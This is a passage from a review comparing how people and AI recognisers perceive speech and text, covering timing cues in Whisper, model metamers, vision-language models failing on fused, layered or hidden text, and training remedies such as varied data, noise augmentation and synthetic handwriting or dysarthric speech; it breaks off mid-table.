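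The listeners misjudged which version helped them most. They rated the version with all the test words slowed as clearer than the baseline for words like "pill" (8.18 against 7.63 out of 10), although they made more errors on it. The researchers call the improvement covert, but they asked for ratings rather than whether anyone had noticed a change of speed, so it is unclear whether listeners could have detected the slowing.

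Whisper seemed to respond quite differently. Its error rate on the test words fell from 21.4% to 16.4% when the whole sentence was slower, but hardly changed with targeted slowing. Tuttösí and colleagues suggest that Whisper's design may make it process timing differently from people, or that it may be able to learn the human pattern but has had too little training on speech that changes speed.

The kinds of error suggest a third possibility: Whisper may have used the targeted timing much as people do to choose between the two vowels, but made new mistakes on the stretched words. At baseline, 28.6% of its errors on test words were words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel". With targeted slowing, 70.8% were. If these percentages cover the same sentences as the error rates, confusions between "peel" and "pill" fell from about 15% of the test words to about 6%, while other errors rose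 from about 6% to about 15%. The listeners had fewer opportunities to make these other errors because they had only four words to choose from. These estimates are rough because Whisper's test had only 73 sentences.

Whisper may also have gained from uniform slowing partly because the baseline was fast. The baseline sentences lasted 0.75 times as long as the synthesiser's normal speech and the slowed ones 1.2 times as long, so much of the slowing only brought the speech back to normal speed.

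In *AIx Speed*, Kawamura and Rekimoto (2023) had 140 Americans and the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 transcribe audiobook sentences at various speeds. Slowing speech below its normal speed increased the recogniser's errors but barely affected people's. Speeding it up increased errors for both, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two. Kawamura and Rekimoto took this as support for using a recogniser in place of listeners when adjusting the speed of videos. But two curves that both rise steadily over a few speeds will nearly always be highly correlated, even if they rise for different reasons, so the correlation is little evidence that people and the recogniser missed the same sounds.

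### Different sounds that a network treats as the same

Experiments with chosen distortions can only reveal differences that somebody thought to test. Model metamers can be used to search for others. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a perceiver cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. A network has metamers too, because it discards information at every layer. For example, if one step only adds two loudness values, 3 + 5 and 7 + 1 both give 8, so no later layer can distinguish them.

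To create a metamer, a program starts with noise and repeatedly adjusts it until a chosen layer produces almost the same numbers as it does for a real recording:

distance = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here x is the recording, x′ is the new sound and f gives the layer's output as a list of numbers. The search stops when the distance is close to zero. This reverses the search for an adversarial example, because the sound changes greatly while the network's response barely changes.

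In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested networks that recognise objects in pictures and others that recognise a spoken word in a short clip. They generated metamers, which are artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as an original does. The networks gave the metamers the same labels as the originals. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but could not recognise many of those made from late layers. If the networks had discarded only information that people also ignore, people should have recognised the same word each time, perhaps in a different voice.

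Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, so the networks differ from one another as well as from people. This counts against any theory that machines all hear in the same way. Training the networks on adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognise, so the mismatch between networks and people depends at least partly on training.

Metamers are weaker evidence about accents. They show that a network labels some sounds as "pan" that nobody would hear as "pan", but accents cause errors when a network fails to recognise a "pan" that people understand. Both errors could have the same cause, but a network could also label many strange noises as words and still handle every accent well. The networks in this study also picked one word from a fixed list, so they did not have to align audio with text or transcribe a sentence.

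### Do people share one set of cues?

People don't all use the same cues to perceive speech, although the argument that recognisers perceive it differently from people often assumes that people do. Tuttösí and colleagues cite research in which Mandarin speakers learning English used vowel length more than vowel quality to distinguish "pill" from "peel", Spanish speakers used both equally and Americans preferred vowel quality. In another experiment, Americans used length to identify some ambiguous French vowels, while French listeners hardly did.

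These people presumably have the same kind of brain but differ in the languages they have heard. A recogniser may likewise give a cue unusual weight because of the speech it was trained on. Whisper seems unaffected by targeted timing, but this is especially hard to interpret because native listeners were also unaffected when the vowels were clear. Whisper looks less human when compared only with French speakers than it would when compared with native speakers, although native speakers would probably have made far fewer errors.

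A stronger test of a difference in processing is whether a recogniser changes cues when its usual one becomes unreliable. Native listeners turned to timing when noise obscured the vowels. Mandarin listeners similarly use length and loudness to understand whispered speech, which lacks the pitch that normally distinguishes many of their words. Tuttösí and colleagues already have noisy versions of the sentences in which native listeners switched to timing. Running those through Whisper, and counting only confusions within each pair, would show whether it also switches to timing.

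## Can general-purpose AI models read what people can read?

General-purpose models read clearly printed text very accurately, but researchers have made images that people read easily and the models can barely read, including some on which people got at least 96% of the texts right and the models almost none. These images are very different from an ordinary change of font or handwriting. Much of the failure seems to come from a lack of training on such images, because a small model that one team trained on similar ones could read most of them.

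### From patches to text

A vision-language model cuts an image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers like those that represent word fragments in an LLM. A transformer encoder processes the tokens, and a language model then writes the answer one word fragment at a time.

The company that runs the model often shrinks an image before the model processes it. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) describes the resizing rules of several services. Claude reduces a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo to 2,212 by 1,659 pixels and divides it into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. A capital letter 12 pixels high in the original photo is then less than 7 pixels high, about a quarter of the height of a patch.

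A dedicated recogniser usually has an easier task than a vision-language model. Another program has already found the line of text and cut it out, and a CTC recogniser can output only the characters of a fixed alphabet. A vision-language model has to find the text itself and can output any text.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two dedicated recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, on old printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text, added formatting codes or put Latin letters into Arabic lines. On the Arabic lines, the dedicated recognisers had both the lowest and the highest median character error rates. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had a rate of 3.1%, and Tesseract had 24.6%. The best vision-language model had 10.5%.

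### Cut and overlaid characters

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested people and models on distorted text in two scripts. They cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined parts of different characters together. They also took 100 eight-letter English words and printed the two halves on top of each other, the first in red and the second in green, so "hardware" became a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

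Ten native readers got every item right. None of the models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right. GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at about 20%. Across all the models and prompts, "keyboard" was read correctly 56% of the time and "hardware" was never read correctly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the structural knowledge people use to divide writing into symbols and put the parts back together, and that larger models alone may not solve this. But their prompts gave the models little help with the English words. The more detailed of the two described the halves as "diagonally fused together" without mentioning their colours, which are the most obvious way to separate them. A prompt that asked for the red letters and then the green ones would have better tested whether the models could separate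 the halves at all.

The Chinese test also depends on knowledge of idioms. These are fixed phrases, and there are fairly few of them, so a reader who makes out a few fragments can often supply the rest. Telling the models that the image contained an idiom raised GPT-5's score from 0% to 5% but lowered Claude's from 1% to 0%. The models probably know most of these idioms, so they seem to have recognised too few fragments for that knowledge to help.

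### A sharp text over a shaded one

In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues used a font designed to mislead AI models while people can still read the hidden message. Each of their 300 images contains two texts of the same length in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other, as in the pair that gives the paper its title. Ten people and six models read the images at two sizes. The table shows how often they got the whole text right:

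| | Outlined text, 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models (lowest to highest) | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |

Shrinking the image merges each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one, which removes the thin outlines and leaves the broad shading. The models could then read the shaded text as well as people could. The small image was made from the large one, so the large one already contained all the information the models needed, and the outlines must have interfered with reading it.

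Instructions did not solve the problem. One prompt explained that there were two texts and told the models to look at the shading as if the image were blurred. With this prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave an average of 1.99 texts per large image instead of 1.09, but it never got the shaded text right. The models' second text usually had nothing to do with the real one. Sometimes they got a few letters right and made plausible guesses at the rest.

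The comparison slightly favours people. The models had one fixed view of each image, while people could view the images from any distance, and leaning back or squinting has much the same effect as shrinking the image. People also saw the images at both sizes, so anyone who saw the small version first knew the shaded text before seeing the large one.

### Hidden text and newer models

No published study appears to have retested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on the idioms or the two-layer images. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It uses 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, collected from a system that checks online content. In these images, the broad shapes of the picture form web addresses, contact details or slogans that people can read directly or by squinting.

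Six people who transcribed the images scored 98.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect transcript. The models did far worse:

| Model | Original image | Reduced to an eighth of its width and height | Reduced to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
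| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the models Zhang and colleagues tested, so general progress had not removed this weakness. The smallest model in the table did best on the original images, most of which mix Chinese characters and Latin letters. Its advantage over Claude came from the Chinese characters. Shrinking the images helped only some models, whereas it had worked for every model on the two-layer images. This may be because text hidden in a photograph has less regular shapes than a font.

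The images are also a biased sample. Peng and colleagues began the project because automatic review was missing text that people had hidden in images, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models miss text in ordinary photos.

### Writing without ink

*The Unwritten Benchmark* (Yadav, Yilmaz and Yang, 2026) removes the written text. Three people wrote single letters with a dry pen on white paper, and the researchers recorded the movement of the hand and the scratching of the pen. One person used standard American letters, one used British cursive, and one went over the strokes twice. The researchers then joined the recordings to make words of two to five letters.

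Twenty people and four models (GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni) tried to identify the words. The score is the proportion of letters that are right and in the right position, so "bot" for "cat" scores a third:

| Style | People, silent video | Best model, silent video | People, sound only | Best model, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 8.9% | 24.6% | 10.0% |
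| Cursive | 65.6% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 9.6% |
| Retraced | 93.9% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 11.7% |

The models scored about as well as they would have without the recordings. Roughly one letter in nine in English text is an "e", so a program that always answered with a row of e's would score about the same. GPT-4o and Qwen often answered with common words such as "the" and "apple", whatever the recording. Yadav and colleagues note that the models sometimes scored lower with sound and video together than with either alone, but differences between scores this close to guessing mean little.

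People found cursive harder to follow than standard letters, and several said a style was easier if they used it themselves. Some moved their fingers along with the video. The differences between styles are rough estimates, because each person completed only 15 trials, leaving about 33 answers for each combination of style and recording. Each style also came from a single writer, and the retraced set used only 17 letters of the alphabet, which may have made those words easier to guess.

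The researchers suggest that the models treat a video as a set of separate pictures and lose the continuous movement of the hand. A simpler explanation is that the models' training data contained hardly any writing without ink. Yadav and colleagues think a specialised system could do the task by tracking the hand and passing its path to a CTC recogniser. They did not build one, but the recogniser for Li and colleagues' motion-sensing pen already reads words by new writers without an image of the ink. That pen measures movement directly, which is easier than working from video.

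### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

All four experiments use unusual stimuli, and two of them use models from 2025 or earlier. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on more ordinary tasks that most people find easy. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. There are 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every question correctly four times:

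score for a group = Π (over its four questions) P(all four tries are right)

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average score for the groups was about 86%. To pass a group, a model must give 16 correct answers in a row. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the groups. The real figure is higher because the errors are concentrated on certain questions.

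Four people each answered one question from every group, once, so they did not have to meet this standard. They were right 90.8% of the time. On a single try, the best models made fewer errors than a typical person did. Someone who slipped at random on 9% of questions would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The 86% shows that the models are not fully reliable, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable.

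A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as mistakes of visual perception. Reading text in images was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Extra reasoning raised the models' group scores on such text by only 5.7 points on average, compared with 28.5 points on tasks with strict rules for wording the answer. A model that has misread a letter can't correct the mistake by reasoning for longer if the letter is missing from its representation of the image.

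These figures exaggerate the weakness, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Models are also improving quickly. The group score on the visual questions rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores also depend on which questions are asked. On the 2,876 visual questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which people can solve, the best of eight models got 65.6% right within three tries.

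### Patch size and resolution

A model can sometimes read letters much smaller than a patch. Vohra and Xu tested this with random five-character codes, which a model can't guess from its knowledge of language. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes correctly when the capitals were 4.2 pixels high, less than a sixth of the height of a patch. One patch can therefore represent parts of several letters in enough detail for the model to read them.

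Shrinking an image limits what a model can read. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet needed capitals 12 pixels high. To check that shrinking was the cause, Vohra and Xu also used an older, stricter size limit, which reduced each side by a further factor of 1.74. If shrinking were the only problem, letters would have to be 1.74 times as high under the stricter limit. The measured ratio was 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5, but only about 1.55 for both on an image half as wide.

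Low resolution is a good explanation for errors on tiny print in a large scan. It can't explain the results with the two-layer images, where the models read the shaded text only after the images had lost more than 98% of their pixels.

### Fine detail or lack of practice?

Peng and colleagues tested three possible reasons why shrinking an image can reveal hidden text: it removes fine detail, reduces the number of tokens, and may change the contrast. When they blurred the images but kept the number of tokens the same, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 26.4 by 5.2 to 14.4 points, depending on the strength of the blur. With the number of tokens fixed at 64, stronger blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Increasing the contrast had no effect. Fine detail was a large part of the problem, although the number of tokens may also matter.

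A simple classifier using the encoder's output could tell almost perfectly whether an image contained hidden text, but it was much worse at identifying the characters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for detecting text, 0.72 for identifying Chinese characters and 0.61 for identifying Latin letters. The model could therefore fail to report text that its encoder had partly detected.

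To test whether this is a permanent limit of the design or a result of training, Peng and colleagues trained the same model on about 5,900 examples, including 3,489 artificial images with hidden text. During training, a second copy of the model received a reduced view and the correct answer, and the first copy learned to match the second copy's predictions from the original image alone. The score rose from 26.5 to 88.6 with the same patches and basic network. It reached 71.1 when they trained only the vision part and 29.3 when they trained only the language part.

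The trained model also did better on images from other collections. It read 25 of the 56 images in one set, up from one before training. Two people who were allowed to squint read an average of 20, so researchers can't assume that people find every hidden text easy to read.

These results are strong evidence that the models failed on hidden text mostly because they lacked suitable training. They also weaken the case that the models lack a segmentation mechanism, although nobody has tried the same training on Zhang and colleagues' idioms. A lack of training may also explain failures on typography. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 models, which read words well but often failed to perceive how the words were printed. It attributes most of these failures to missing training data, but one exception points to the models' design.

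### Do the models read or guess?

To test how much the systems rely on language, Karamolegkou and colleagues printed Greek and Arabic text with the letters scrambled and counted a transcript as correct only if it reproduced the scrambled text. Scrambling raised the median character error rate by 2.5 to 6.1 points for the dedicated recognisers and by 10.6 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models. Changing the order of whole words had little effect on either type of system.

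A strong language prior may have led the models to correct the scrambled words to real ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar letter sequences may also be harder for the models to process. Further tests on the Greek pages suggest that the cause of errors varies between models. The image influenced olmOCR-2-7B's output less when the model wrote a wrong but real word than when it confused similar letters. The reverse was true for Qwen3-VL-8B.

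Reliance on language can't be the main reason the models missed the hidden text, since training the language part alone hardly helped. It better explains what they write after the visual part has failed, such as "apple" for an inkless word or an invented phrase for the shaded layer. But when Vohra and Xu's codes were far too small to read, the models rarely claimed to have read them. On multiple-choice questions about details lost in large photos, however, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases and the two Claude models in 5% to 9%.

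### Distance from ordinary changes of style

A new font or an unfamiliar hand changes the shapes of letters, but each letter normally stays whole and does not share its space with other text. Zhang and colleagues broke up the characters or printed them over one another, İncidelen and colleagues added a competing text, and Yadav and colleagues removed the ink. A model could fail all these tests and still read a new font without difficulty.

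The inkless recordings come closest to a study of style because they include three ways of writing. But the models did no better than guessing on standard letters, so the results can't show whether cursive makes them less accurate.

İncidelen and colleagues suggest testing more realistic examples of layered text, such as stamps, watermarks and overwritten archive pages. The strength of each layer would matter in these tests. Peng and colleagues varied how strongly hidden text showed through in 200 artificial scenes, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell gradually as the text became fainter, from nearly perfect at a strength of 1.2 to 89% at 0.9 and about 60% at 0.5. They did not measure how people's accuracy changed with strength, so their study does not show how much fainter a stamp could be before people began to misread it too.

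## What makes a recogniser less sensitive to style?

Training on more varied data has done more than any other remedy to make recognisers less sensitive to style. Adding noise to the training data, generating artificial handwriting or speech, and giving a model a few transcribed examples of a new speaker's speech also reduce errors. But each of these helps with only some kinds of change, and a remedy can lower the average error rate while widening the gap between easy and difficult speakers.

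### Training on more varied speech

Before Whisper, a typical academic collection for training speech recognisers contained about 1,000 hours of transcribed speech, often from a single source such as audiobooks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings that had transcripts on the internet, with many different speakers, rooms and microphones. They compared a large Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech audiobooks. The two had the same word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech, but Whisper was far better on everything else:

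| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| News read aloud (WSJ) | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Talks (TED-LIUM) | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Whisper and the other recogniser did about equally well on the clean audiobook recordings in LibriSpeech, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across 13 other test sets.

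Radford and colleagues argue that such tests had also distorted comparisons with people, because people transcribe LibriSpeech without the special practice a recogniser gets from training on it. Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech equalled or beat a person on it but made about twice as many errors as the same person on other recordings. The best Whisper models roughly matched the person on both. Only one person took part in that comparison, but a separate test on 25 recordings gave a similar result, with professional transcribers beating Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

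Whisper also differed from wav2vec 2.0 in design and had hundreds of times as much transcribed speech, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of variety. Whisper's developers built their text normalisation by looking for harmless differences that were counted as Whisper's errors, and they acknowledge that this could favour it.

The amount of data alone can't explain much of the gain in English, at least beyond a certain point. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on random portions of the collection. Its average English WER was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours, 14.4% with 13,600, 10.9% with 54,500 and 9.9% with all 681,000. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and removed one point. Languages with fewer recordings were still on the steep part of the curve. Comparing languages, the team found that the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training hours,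 which corresponds to

WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

because 16 to the power of 1/4 is 2. If a language had a WER of 40% with 100 hours, this relation would predict 20% with 1,600 hours and 10% with 25,600. An uncommon accent of English may be in the same position as one of these languages, since a huge collection can still contain very little of it.

Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, came closer to isolating the effect of the data by keeping Whisper's design and changing only the training data. They trained one model on 113,000 hours of English from academic collections and another on the same amount from the web. The web-trained model had a lower average WER. It also did better on CORAAL and on recordings of noisy dinner parties than its LibriSpeech result would predict. Neither model had trained on either set of recordings. So the source of the data matters even when the amount and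 the design stay the same.

The accuracy of the transcripts mattered more than their quantity. Many transcripts on the web are the output of other recognisers, and a line that repeats the previous one is one sign of this. When Ngo and colleagues removed transcripts with repeated lines, they lost 40% of their data, but the average WER of their smallest model fell from 37.2% to 22.7%. Giving a slightly larger model 20 times as many hours of filtered data lowered its WER by only 2.1 points.

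Later recognisers have improved further on some unfamiliar styles. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2026) reports a WER of 7.8% for Whisper large v2 and 5.5% to 6.8% for five other models, in tests on people reading English as a second language. But a newer recogniser can be better on average and worse on a particular style. In Ngo and colleagues' results for short recordings, the average WER fell from 12.1% with Whisper large v2 to 11.7% with large v3, while the WER on CORAAL rose from 16.2% to 18.7%. The rise may depend on how the recordings were cut, because the two versions were almost equal on full-length CORAAL interviews (19.6% and 19.4%). In both cases, the newer version brought these speakers little or no benefit. The call-centre test also found that the most accurate recognisers still have large relative gaps between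 accents.

### Adding noise and distortion

Engineers can also create variety by altering recordings they already have. For example, they can add traffic noise to an utterance and leave its transcript unchanged. To fit the training data, the network must then rely on properties of speech that survive the noise. A related method, SpecAugment, hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency. For handwriting, engineers can slant, blur or recolour the lines. In *Quo Vadis Handwritten Text Generation for Handwritten Text Recognition?*, Pippi, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2025) slanted some of their training lines by up to 50 degrees in one direction and 30 in the other.

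Baranger and Maison's experiment with spoken commands shows both the benefit and the cost. They mixed engine sounds, explosions and gunshots into the training recordings at signal-to-noise ratios between −5 and 25 dB. The table shows the lowest error rate that any of their models achieved in each test. The last column adds HuBERT, a large speech network pretrained by other researchers, whose output replaced the usual description of the sound:

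| Test | Clean training | Noise added | Noise added, with HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, clean | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Same collection, new recordings of similar noise | 15.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Same collection, other kinds of noise | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Speakers from another collection, clean | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Training with noise cut errors in noise by at least half, even for kinds of noise the models had not trained on. The rise in errors on speakers from another collection, mentioned earlier, may have happened because small networks can use only a limited number of cues, and because the cues that best survived the noise were more specific to the voices or microphones in the training collection.

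HuBERT more than made up for the loss. It had already been trained on a large amount of other speech, so the improvement is partly another benefit of wider data. But the 2.0% combines the effects of HuBERT and the noise, so the noise may still have reduced accuracy somewhat on those speakers.

Radford and colleagues found that natural variety in training data can provide some of the benefit of deliberately added noise. Several recognisers trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper when there was little noise, but Whisper beat all of them in pub noise at signal-to-noise ratios below 10 dB. Whisper's training data already contained many imperfect recordings, and nobody had deliberately added noise to it.

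Augmentation works for changes that a program can imitate without altering the words. It sometimes helps with other changes too. For example, training on specked print also helped with partly covered words. But adding noise to a recording or changing its speed can't make an Ohioan's "pan" sound like an Aucklander's. To imitate an accent or somebody's handwriting, engineers need a model of that style.

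### Generating handwriting in a particular style

Early handwriting generators helped recognisers only a little. *Adversarial Generation of Handwritten Text Images Conditioned on Sequences* (2019) reports that training on both real and generated images slightly improved recognition on the French Rimes collection.

Newer generators can imitate a particular person's writing from a small sample. *Zero-Shot Styled Text Image Generation, but Make It Autoregressive* (Pippi, Quattrini and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Emuru. One network divides an image of a line into vertical slices, represents each slice as a list of numbers and learns to rebuild the writing without its background. A transformer then receives a sample line, its transcript and some new text, and continues the sequence of slices until the new text is complete. The team trained both networks on lines of text in more than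 100,000 fonts, with no real handwriting.

The *Quo Vadis* study tested whether such images help a recogniser read real manuscripts. The researchers used Emuru and two other generators to imitate the handwriting in three historical collections. They trained a recogniser with LSTM layers and CTC on the generated lines, then continued its training on different amounts of the real manuscript. These are the lowest character error rates (CERs) for each manuscript:

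| Manuscript | Generated lines only | Generated lines and 10% of the real ones | Generated lines and all the real ones | All the real lines, no generated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacomo Leopardi (Italian, early 19th century) | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| George Washington (English, 1755) | 15.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Saint Gall (Latin, 9th century) | 18.1% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

The gains carry over to real handwriting when real lines are scarce. A recogniser trained on generated lines and 10% of the Saint Gall training set, about 47 lines, reached a CER of 6.7%. With the full training set, the generated lines made almost no difference. The small improvements in the table are doubtful because each figure is the best of 24 combinations of generator and filter. Adding all of Emuru's lines to the full real set, without filtering out the bad ones, raised the CER for all three manuscripts.

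Closely imitating the target handwriting may also matter less than it seems. Emuru's imitations led to CERs of 15.3% on the Washington papers and 18.1% on Saint Gall. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza got CERs that were not much higher, 16.9% and 21.4%, with ordinary handwriting fonts and a similar recogniser, even though Emuru's imitations were based on samples of the actual manuscripts and used more suitable texts. The two studies differ in other details, but a wide range of generic fonts seems to provide most of the benefit. Pippi and colleagues also found that variety became more useful than close imitation once they had more than about 130 real lines.

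Training a recogniser on a new style helps it with that style but may not help it with others. For example, a recogniser trained to read Washington's handwriting may be no better than before at reading anybody else's.

### Generating atypical speech

Synthetic speech can help recognisers with speakers missing from most training collections, such as people with dysarthria, a disorder in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Recordings of dysarthric speech are scarce, and since each patient has only one voice, a synthesiser can easily fail to separate a patient's articulation from their voice.

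Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation*, separated the two. Their synthesiser represents a voice as one list of numbers, s, and a patient's articulation as another, p, and adds them:

h = s + p

The sum, h, controls how the synthesiser pronounces a text. To keep signs of dysarthria out of s, the team trained a classifier to detect the disorder from s, while adjusting s so that the classifier would fail. They also converted the patients' recordings into healthy people's voices, which gave the synthesiser examples of the same articulation in several voices. It could then combine any patient's articulation with any voice.

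The team tested this on TORGO, a collection with eight dysarthric speakers. They left out one speaker at a time, trained the synthesiser and a medium-sized Whisper on the others, and tested Whisper on real recordings of the speaker left out. For the four people with severe dysarthria, the average WER was 40.9% after training on real recordings alone. Adding synthetic speech lowered it to 29.3% when the amount was 20% of the real speech, and to 22.2% when the two amounts were equal.

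Extra training material explains only part of the improvement. When the team added the same amount of synthetic speech without separating voice from articulation, the WER for the severe group was 34.2%, so 12 of the roughly 19 points of improvement depended on how they made the speech. Real recordings still worked better than synthetic ones when the team used only one kind.

TORGO is small, and its speakers read many of the same words and sentences. Whisper may have learned some of the test wording from the other speakers, which would make all these error rates lower than in conversation. The shared wording would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of synthetic speech.

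### Training on how long people take to read

Apart from the transcripts, none of these methods uses information about human perception. Grieggs, Shen and colleagues (2019) added some in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Handwritten Document Transcription* by timing people as they read. For modern English and French, readers typed out whole lines. For a 9th-century Latin manuscript, readers trained in old handwriting identified single characters, and the team averaged their times over each line.

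The team assumed that people read easy lines quickly, and that a recogniser should pay the highest price for mistakes on those lines. For each line i, they subtracted the reading time r from the longest time in the collection:

zᵢ = r_max − rᵢ

They then added a penalty to the usual CTC loss:

loss = Σ (over lines i) [ −log P(correct transcript of i | image of i) + CERᵢ × zᵢ ]

In an invented example, the longest reading time is 30 seconds. A line that takes 5 seconds to read has a z of 25, and one that takes 28 seconds has a z of 2. If the recogniser gets 10% of the characters wrong on both, the extra penalty is 2.5 for the easy line and 0.2 for the hard one.

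The formula leaves open how the new term would affect training. A training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A tiny change hardly ever alters the number of wrong characters, so the program could not use the new term, as written, to work out which way to adjust the weights. The term could affect training if the program used it differently, for example by multiplying the CTC loss by it, which would make the easy lines count for more.

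Grieggs and colleagues tested the method on IAM, Rimes and the Latin manuscript with three network designs. They trained networks in pairs that started from the same random weights, one with the ordinary CTC loss and one with the new loss. The new loss gave a lower CER on the test lines in 40 of 44 pairs. The paper reports average reductions of between 1.6% and 16.4% of the original error. The largest was for a CRNN on Rimes, from 7.47% to 6.33%. The same design improved from 6.78% to 6.45% on the Latin manuscript, but only from 7.81% to 7.76% on IAM. (The paper gives the IAM improvement as 2.95%, but those two error rates imply 0.6%.)

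Forty wins in 44 pairs are very unlikely to be luck, but the human measurements may not be responsible for them. Any added term that treats some lines differently from others may regularise a network, meaning that it stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. All 88 networks in the paired comparison used either real reading times or none, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

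A control with shuffled measurements could show whether people's reading times helped the recogniser. The researchers would assign each reading time to a random line, which would keep the size and spread of the penalties but remove any connection with how readable each line is. If shuffled times helped as much as real ones, people's reading speed would have contributed nothing. It would also be worth replacing the reading times with another recogniser's error rates. Untidy lines are probably hard for both people and machines, and if the error rates worked equally well, there would be no need to time readers.

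The paper says the aim is to make the output more "human like", but a lower character error rate (CER) is not evidence of that. Researchers could check by measuring whether the new networks make mistakes on the same lines as human readers more often than the earlier networks did.

### How fast people adapt to an accent

People usually understand a speaker with a strong accent better after listening for a short time, without special training. *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech* describes an experiment by Clarke and Garrett in which native English speakers responded more slowly to a Spanish-accented speaker than to a native one, but the difference shrank after one minute. Ann Bradlow and Tessa Bent showed in 2008 that listeners adapt both to speakers who are easy to understand at first and to those who are not, although stronger accents take more exposure.

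Some of the improvement listeners show as they hear more of an accent comes from practice with the task. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners improved similarly with native and non-native accents, fastest over the first ten trials and then levelling off.

Practice with one speaker can also help listeners understand another. Bradlow, Bassard and Paller (2023), in *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, played listeners 60 sentences spoken by one or more non-native speakers of English. This sometimes helped them understand a different speaker with a different first language. Practising with the test speaker was not consistently better than practising with somebody else.

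Listeners often benefit from hearing several speakers during practice. Aoki and Zellou (2025) point out in *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* that earlier experiments had not separated the number of speakers from the variety of their pronunciation. The same problem affects comparisons of recognisers trained on large and small collections of speech, because a larger collection usually contains more varied speech.

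### Giving a model a few examples

Some models can become more accurate on a new speaker without any change to their weights. The user puts a few recordings of the speaker, with their transcripts, into the model's input before the recording to transcribe. This is called in-context learning, and it only helps while the examples are in the input.

Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, tested it on Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal. Twelve examples, lasting about 50 seconds in total, lowered the WER by an average of 1.2 points, or 19.7%. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples, and the improvement levelled off at about 6 to 10. These are the WERs for the three collections of read speech:

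| Speakers | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 6 examples | 12 examples |
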